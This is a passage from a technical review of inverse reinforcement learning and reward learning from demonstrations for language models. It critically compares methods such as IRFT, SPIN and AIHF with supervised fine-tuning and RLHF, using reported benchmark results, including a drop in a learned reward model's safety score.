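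Stale samples also break the equivalence. In the earlier example of an expert who chooses three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the updates shrink to zero as the policy approaches the expert's. If all the samples came from the uniform starting policy, the expected update would stay at its initial value. The policy would move past the expert's probabilities and eventually put all its probability on the first action. Chen and colleagues recognised that the linear loss has no minimum, and chose the logistic loss to prevent this runaway growth.

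The logistic function weights each pair's update. Let Δ be the log-ratio of the demonstration minus that of the generated response. The pair's update is multiplied by 1/(1 + e^Δ), so pairs that the model already separates well count for less. At the start, the model equals the reference, so Δ is zero and the weight is one half for every pair. The first expected step is therefore an SFT step at half the size. Later, the weights depend on which response the model generated, so the second term no longer averages to zero.

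Where this leads depends on the coefficient that multiplies the log-ratios, which Chen and colleagues call λ. They show that an iteration run to its optimum gives

new policy ∝ old policy × (expert / old policy)^(1/λ)

With λ = 1, one iteration reproduces the expert's distribution exactly, as SFT would. With λ = 0.1, one iteration would move the uniform policy in the example to a probability of more than 99.999% on the first action. If β = 0.1 plays this role in IRFT, its loss favours a policy much sharper than the data distribution, though a short training run may stop well before reaching it. Chen and colleagues also prove that SPIN settles only when the model's distribution equals that of the data, which also maximises SFT's likelihood. In theory, then, SPIN and SFT have the same optimum, but they approach it differently and treat limited data differently.

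### The argument from distribution shift

Li and colleagues give two reasons to expect ML-IRL to work better than SFT. One is distribution shift. A model trained only on expert text may write something no expert would, and then have to continue from a passage unlike anything in its training data. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, repeat this argument in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They cite a classical result that the losses from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps, and say that a learned reward gives the policy an objective in unfamiliar states.

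The same tutorial also contains much of the case against this. It cites recent work in which exactly minimising the SFT loss gives guarantees that do not worsen over long sequences, and it notes that text is a simpler environment than the ones researchers usually use to study behaviour cloning. Real training doesn't reach the exact minimum, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study that measures how much that matters. Swamy and colleagues add that interaction normally helps because a learner can practise recovering from its mistakes, whereas a language model usually cannot delete what it has written. Self-generated responses can make a bad opening less likely, but the demonstrations contain no examples of how to continue after one.

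The second reason is the contrast itself. Li and colleagues trained models on only the preferred responses from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of response pairs that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. On test pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected responses higher log-probabilities than the preferred ones, while RFT and IRFT did the reverse. This shows that the practical algorithms behave differently from SFT. It is weaker evidence that they learned what people prefer, because a response's total log-probability also tends to fall with its length.

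### When a separate reward model helps

There is a stronger case that RFT differs from supervised fine-tuning, because its reward model is a separate network that may generalise differently. Swamy and colleagues studied the corresponding question for preference data, where a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the data it was fitted to, and sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that RLHF and direct maximum-likelihood training have the same solution if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards and optimisation is exact.

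They still found a gap between online and offline training when they used DPO for both to train Pythia models to summarise text. The offline version trained on human preference pairs. The online version generated 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the same pairs, and trained on the best and worst. The online version won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

Swamy and colleagues explain this with a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn the simple judge from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning can then be limited to policies that are optimal for simple judges. This restriction serves the same purpose as the bound R in the three-response example, but is more plausible.

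Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation on two tasks where judging should be about as hard as generating. Online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most for two-word summaries, and it brought no improvement when the reward counted words shared with a particular reference summary. Both results fit the prediction. They argue that the same reasoning covers SFT, but they ran these tests on preference data, so the results support RFT only by analogy.

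Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the related claim that rewards computed from a policy's log-ratios are less accurate because the model must also learn to generate good responses. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The log-ratio reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though the underlying language model generated no correct cycles.

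They attribute the usual weakness of log-ratio rewards to reliance on superficial cues in the wording, so raising the reward of one response may not raise the reward of a paraphrase. Separate reward models coped better with paraphrases and translations, while log-ratio rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The Hamiltonian experiment is discouraging for IRFT in another way, because IRFT's output is the policy, and the experiment shows that a policy can give an accurate log-ratio reward yet never produce a correct answer.

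In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) construct a case with a sparse true reward in which RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO. But when the reward model cannot represent the true reward or the policy model cannot represent the best policy, either method can perform better, depending on which model is limited. A separate reward model can therefore help even though the likelihood objectives are the same, but it is not guaranteed to.

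### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested RFT on Pythia-1.4B, with a one-billion-parameter Pythia as the reward model. They first fine-tuned the policy on about 160,000 preferred responses from Anthropic-HH. They then used a published seven-billion-parameter reward model to select the 10,000 highest-scoring responses, and compared further SFT with RFT on those. RFT's responses scored higher on average and beat SFT's more than half the time. The comparison is fair in that both methods used the same demonstrations, but RFT used considerably more computation, and the seven-billion-parameter model that selected the data also judged the results.

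They tested IRFT on Pythia-1.4B and on Zephyr-7B, a model that had already been through SFT. Both trained on 50,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. The scores are averages over the six benchmarks of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard:

| Training | Epochs | Pythia-1.4B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 2 | 37.27 | – |
| IRFT, T = 1 (SPIN, first round) | 2 | 37.35 | 60.32 |
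| IRFT, T = 5 | 2 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| IRFT, T = 8 | 2 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| IRFT, T = 2 (SPIN, second round) | 4 | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| IRFT, T = 10 | 4 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| IRFT, T = 16 | 4 | 37.57 | 60.25 |

On Pythia, the best IRFT average is 0.42 points above SFT, but IRFT trained for twice as many epochs. With equal training, it leads by at most 0.16 points. The average listed for T = 16 is also wrong, since the six scores average 38.02, not 37.57. On Zephyr, the best IRFT run beats SPIN's second round by only 0.01 points. More frequent generation doesn't consistently help, since T = 8 and T = 16 both score below SPIN on Zephyr. The tables don't report variation across repeated runs.

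The main Zephyr comparison leaves out SFT because Li and colleagues expected further SFT to make the model worse. Their appendix includes an SFT comparison using LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small set of added weights. SFT raised the average score from 59.48 to 59.86, while SPIN reached 60.13 and IRFT with T = 5 reached 60.87. This is the paper's best evidence for IRFT over SFT, but about 60% of the one-point lead comes from a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

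Chen and colleagues had reported a larger gain for SPIN, from 58.14 to 63.16 over four iterations, while extra epochs of SFT added less than one point. Li and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to a newer version of Zephyr, the starting model. Using the same software for both versions, they measured scores of 26.23 for the old one and 34.19 for the new one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That eight-point difference is much larger than any difference between the training methods' average scores.

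Li and colleagues also tested the LoRA models' implicit rewards on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset the models hadn't been trained on. The log-ratio reward ranked the preferred response higher in 42.6% of pairs after SFT, 42.8% after SPIN and 55.6% after IRFT with T = 5. More frequent generation made a clear difference, but the resulting reward is still only slightly better than random guessing, which would score 50%.

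## How good are the rewards learned in the later language-model work?

The implicit rewards from IRFT identified human-preferred responses only slightly better than chance. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) returned to a separate reward model, as in RFT, and trained it over several rounds. Siliang Zeng and Mingyi Hong, two of the original ML-IRL authors, wrote it with four researchers from Amazon.

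### Repeated rounds of reward learning

The bilevel problem is the same as before, with β = 1, and each round in the experiments follows the steps of RFT. The reward model trains on pairs in which the demonstration counts as preferred and the current policy's response as rejected, and the policy then trains against the new reward. The reward step minimises the usual RLHF loss:

−E[ log σ( r(x,y;θ) − r(x,ỹ;θ) ) ], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

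Zeng and colleagues derive the ML-IRL gradient but use the logistic loss instead, because both raise the rewards of demonstrations relative to those of generated responses. In their 2026 tutorial, they justify the logistic loss by noting that the linear loss is unbounded, as Chen and colleagues did for SPIN.

The substitution changes what the reward measures. With unlimited data and training to the optimum, the logistic loss gives

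r(x,y) = log( π_E(y|x) / π_k(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt

where π_E is the expert's policy and π_k is the policy that generated the rejected responses. Take the earlier expert with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a uniform starting policy. The first round gives rewards of 0.742, −0.511 and −1.204, and the policy step then reproduces the expert exactly. In the second round, the demonstrations and the generated responses have the same distribution, so the best reward is constant. The policy step still uses the original reference model, so it returns the uniform policy. The exact gradient would be zero at this point and would leave the reward alone.

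Kang found the same defect in GAIL's classifier. Real training stops well short of these optima, so it doesn't necessarily undo its own progress. But a reward learned in a late round mostly measures how the demonstrations still differ from an already trained policy, rather than general quality.

### Summaries from a larger model

The first experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of online posts to summarise. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters generated 10,000 summaries as demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on them, then ran the loop with PPO.

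GPT-4o compared the small model's summaries with those of the large model, which has about seven times as many parameters. The small model won 24% of comparisons after SFT and 33% after the repeated rounds. The reward model also became more accurate on human comparisons it had not seen in training. This is better evidence about the reward than the win rate is, because it tests the reward directly.

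The small model's training uses no preference labels, which fits the paper's subtitle, "without explicit human preferences". But the demonstrations came from a 6.9B model that had been through RLHF with human comparisons, so human preferences had already shaped every one of them. The experiment shows that a smaller model can recover some of the benefit of RLHF by learning from the larger model's outputs, but not that the method would work as well with summaries that people had simply been asked to write.

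### Two rounds on UltraChat

The second experiment started from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on UltraChat. Zeng and colleagues used UltraChat responses as the preferred examples and the policy's own responses as the rejected ones. To save memory, they replaced PPO with online DPO, using the reward model to pick the best and worst of 32 responses to each prompt.

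In the table, MT-Bench tests the policy on two-turn questions, and a language model grades its answers from 1 to 10. RewardBench tests the reward model by measuring how often it ranks the better of two responses higher, so random guessing scores about 50%.

| Training | Open LLM Leaderboard | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.03 | 5.37 | 55.91 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 59.84 | 3.29 | 38.89 |
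| Repeated reward learning, round 1 | 61.73 | 6.33 | 68.45 |
| Repeated reward learning, round 2 | 62.76 | 6.60 | 69.78 |

The leaderboard average rose by 2.73 points, but TruthfulQA accounts for almost two thirds of the gain. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.72 to 58.10.

The comparison with SPIN is less favourable to the new method than it looks. SPIN scored 6.16 on MT-Bench after one round, close to the new method's 6.33, but collapsed in the second. After two rounds it scored only 24.79 on the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 41.24 for the new method, and this difference accounts for 94% of the gap in their leaderboard averages. On the other five benchmarks, their averages differ by only 0.23 points. An earlier paper from the same group reported 39.50 for SPIN on GSM8K from the same starting model, so the collapse probably reflects this particular training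 run.

The gap between the rewards is harder to dismiss, because even after its first round, SPIN's log-ratio reward averaged only 43.80 on RewardBench, almost 25 points below the separate reward model. This fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that log-ratio rewards depend more on superficial wording than separate reward models do.

### Why the safety score fell

The RewardBench safety score fell from 62.15 to 50.16 after one round and 48.92 after two, a drop that the overall average doesn't show. The safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers refusals when requests are dangerous and helpful answers when harmless requests only sound dangerous. The final reward model does no better than chance on these pairs. The starting score came from a checkpoint with no reward training, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model lost a real ability to judge safety.

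Zeng and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the ML-IRL gradient suggests a reason. With a linear reward, the weight on a feature changes only if that feature appears at different rates in the demonstrations and the policy's responses. UltraChat consists of general dialogue. If both the demonstrations and the policy answer almost every question, refusals don't distinguish them, and training gives the reward no information about when to refuse. If the demonstrations also tend to be more detailed, a neural-network reward may learn to favour detail everywhere, including in answers to dangerous requests.

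A reward learned from general dialogue can therefore contain whatever separates good answers from the current model's answers, such as relevance, completeness, style and some kinds of correctness. It can't be expected to contain a boundary that the data never show, such as which requests to refuse. Adding demonstrations of refusals would help, provided that the policy sometimes complied with the same requests, but adding more general dialogue wouldn't. The paper doesn't test whether the policies trained on these rewards became less safe.

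The reward model may also learn to recognise who wrote a response. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that labelling all expert text as positive and all policy text as negative encourages a reward model to judge style instead of reasoning. This problem could affect the best RewardBench result, a rise in the reasoning score from 74.08 to 87.88. In the benchmark's mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and a language model generated the wrong ones, so a reward model could score well by detecting model-written text without checking the mathematics.

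### Adding preference data

Preference data can supply the missing contrasts. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both kinds of data. The authors include all four who introduced ML-IRL, and they call the method Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF):

upper level: maximise over θ: w₁ E_demo[ log π_θ(y|x) ] + E_pref[ log σ( r(x,y_w;θ) − r(x,y_l;θ) ) ]

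Here y_w is the preferred response in a pair, y_l is the rejected one, and w₁ is the weight on demonstrations. The first term is the ML-IRL likelihood and the second is the RLHF reward loss. The lower level is the same as in RFT. Each reward update adds w₁ times the ML-IRL gradient to the gradient from the preference pairs. The algorithm as printed uses the exact ML-IRL gradient, without the logistic function of the 2025 paper. It converges to a stationary point at the usual K^(−1/2) rate.

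If w₁ = 0, the upper level no longer depends on the policy, so one can fit the reward first and optimise the policy afterwards, as in RLHF. Standard RLHF uses demonstrations only in SFT, to produce the starting model.

Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two equally good responses. Each appears 50 times in the demonstrations, and the first is preferred in six of ten comparisons. RLHF multiplies the odds from the two datasets and gives the first response a probability of 0.6. AIHF pools all 110 observations and gives it 56/110, or about 0.51, which is closer to the true value of 0.5.

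The two methods have different goals, but the difference doesn't appear when the responses are equally good. Suppose people really choose the first response 70% of the time, and both datasets are large enough to show this. AIHF gives that response a probability of 0.70, while RLHF squares the 7-to-3 odds and gives it 0.84. The higher probability is an error if the goal is to reproduce people's choices, but an advantage if the goal is to give the better response more often than the demonstrators did.

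The smaller language-model experiments used Anthropic-HH. Li and colleagues selected 10,000 preferred responses as demonstrations and trained Pythia policies of several sizes with a 1.4B reward model. A separate 7B reward model scored the results. With 5,000 preference pairs, the 1B policy scored 1.17 after AIHF, 0.71 after RLHF and 0.46 after DPO. With 10,000 pairs, AIHF scored 1.19 and RLHF 0.90. AIHF's lead over RLHF was smaller with more preference data, which makes sense if the demonstrations compensate for missing comparisons. But people had already chosen these demonstrations over alternative responses, so they contain more preference information than ordinary SFT data would.

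The larger experiment started from the same Mistral model as the 2025 paper and used 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 61,100 UltraFeedback preference pairs. AIHF averaged 64.75 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, compared with 63.19 for DPO and 59.46 for the starting model. (The starting model's score differs from the 60.03 above because the two papers score one benchmark differently.) The paper also lists an "RLHF model" at 61.68, but this is Zephyr-7B-beta, whose developers trained it with DPO. The leaderboard results therefore include no comparison with RLHF that uses a separate reward model.

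Most of AIHF's lead over DPO doesn't require a separate reward model either. Direct AIHF, which adds an SFT loss to the DPO loss, scored 64.29. Its results improved as the weight on the SFT loss fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. Such a small weight may have little effect, so other differences between the training runs could explain part of the lead over DPO.

The RewardBench scores show more clearly what each kind of data contributes. The table combines results from both papers, whose reward models started from the same checkpoint. "Chat Hard" contains pairs of responses that are hard to tell apart, including some in which the worse response looks good on the surface.

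| Reward model trained on | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting checkpoint) | 37.29 | 50.11 | 62.15 | 74.08 | 55.91 |
| Demonstrations, two rounds | 79.61 | 62.72 | 48.92 | 87.88 | 69.78 |
| Preference data | 95.11 | 56.58 | 63.69 | 69.22 | 71.15 |
| Both (AIHF) | 94.41 | 55.37 | 63.98 | 76.75 | 72.63 |

The reward learned from demonstrations alone came within 1.4 points of the average score for the reward learned from preference data, which is impressive for a method that needs no comparisons. The two rewards have different strengths, though, and AIHF's advantage over preference data alone comes almost entirely from its reasoning score. Its safety score shows that adding demonstrations need not cause a collapse in safety when preference data are present. But 64% is a poor result, and the preference data barely improved on the starting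 checkpoint.

### Related methods from other groups

Other researchers have learned rewards from demonstrations for language models, but each paper below tests its own method, so none is an independent test of ML-IRL.

*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to ML-IRL in its mathematics, and it cites the original ML-IRL paper as the nearest earlier work. Its upper level also maximises the likelihood of the data, and its lower level trains a model by reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. The reward is the negative of a weighted squared distance between the model's output and the correct one. For Gaussian data, the paper proves that the best weights are proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance, so errors count for less where the data are noisier.

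The experiments used tables of data and simulated robots, and left language models to future work. Accuracy on a credit-default dataset rose from 79.8% with ordinary maximum likelihood to 82.0%. In predicting the motion of a simulated robot from expert data, the squared error fell from 5.39 to 1.76, but the negative log-likelihood worsened from 0.49 to 2.08. Computing the reward also requires the correct output, so it couldn't serve as a reward model for new prompts.

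An earlier study at Google DeepMind did use language models. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared SFT with GAIL and a version of IQ-Learn on T5 and PaLM 2 models. (Wulfmeier later co-wrote the 2026 tutorial with Hong's group.) They rewrote the IQ-Learn loss as SFT plus a penalty:

E_expert[ −log π(a|s) + λ ( log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′) )² ]

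Here the action a is the next token, and the expression inside the square is the model's implied reward for it. Setting λ to zero gives SFT, while a larger λ keeps the implied rewards small. The offline version needs no generated text, so an update of the smallest T5 model took only slightly longer than with SFT (196 milliseconds compared with 189).

IQ-Learn gave small improvements in summarisation, mathematics and translation, and larger gains in output diversity. GAIL was difficult to stabilise. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards correlated with the quality of generated text, using a version of IQ-Learn that trained partly on the model's own outputs. The rank correlation with a standard summarisation score was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for rewards derived from SFT. The correlation with correct answers on GSM8K was only 0.17. The summarisation score counts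 words shared with a reference summary, so the 0.64 correlation is mainly evidence that text resembling the demonstrations gets higher rewards.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that token-level SFT without discounting is equivalent to a reduced form of IQ-Learn's objective. Every SFT model therefore already implies a reward for each token, which makes the contrast with SFT less clear. The near-zero correlations that Wulfmeier and colleagues found suggest that this reward is of little use in its raw form. *Beyond Imitation* measures it relative to a baseline before using it for further reinforcement learning.

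More recent work focuses on reasoning, where a reward could judge the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Fanconi and colleagues adapted AIRL to learn from written-out expert solutions. To discourage their reward model from judging style, they also label the policy's own solutions as positive when the final answer matches the expert's. The negative examples are solutions with a different answer and expert solutions with inserted errors.

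The later work tested three models on mathematics, medical questions and a broad set of science questions. With the best choice of how often to give rewards, the method beat SFT in seven of nine settings. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.8% of problems correctly when the reward came only at the end of a solution and 38.4% when it came at every token, compared with 70.1% after SFT. Using the learned reward to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. These are large gains, but the method relied on matching final answers, which is close to having an answer checker, and SFT did not have that signal.

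*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) replaces a task-specific checker with a critic trained to distinguish the policy's answers from the expert's. The policy is trained to make its answers look like the expert's. Both write out their reasoning and learn by reinforcement learning. The method is similar to Zeng and colleagues' training loop and has the same risk that the critic learns to identify the source of an answer rather than judge its quality.

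*rePIRL* (2026) learns a reward for each token from expert solutions, without labels for individual steps. A policy can also learn directly from those solutions, but the paper argues that an explicit reward is still useful because it can be combined with other rewards. For example, a developer could add a penalty for length if the expert's reasoning contains redundant steps.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rewards for agents as computer code, and improves the code by evolutionary search until the reward fits the expert's behaviour. It reports accurate rewards on simulated robots, a grid world and Android phone tasks. People can read and check such code, so a missing safety rule would be easier to find than in a neural-network reward.
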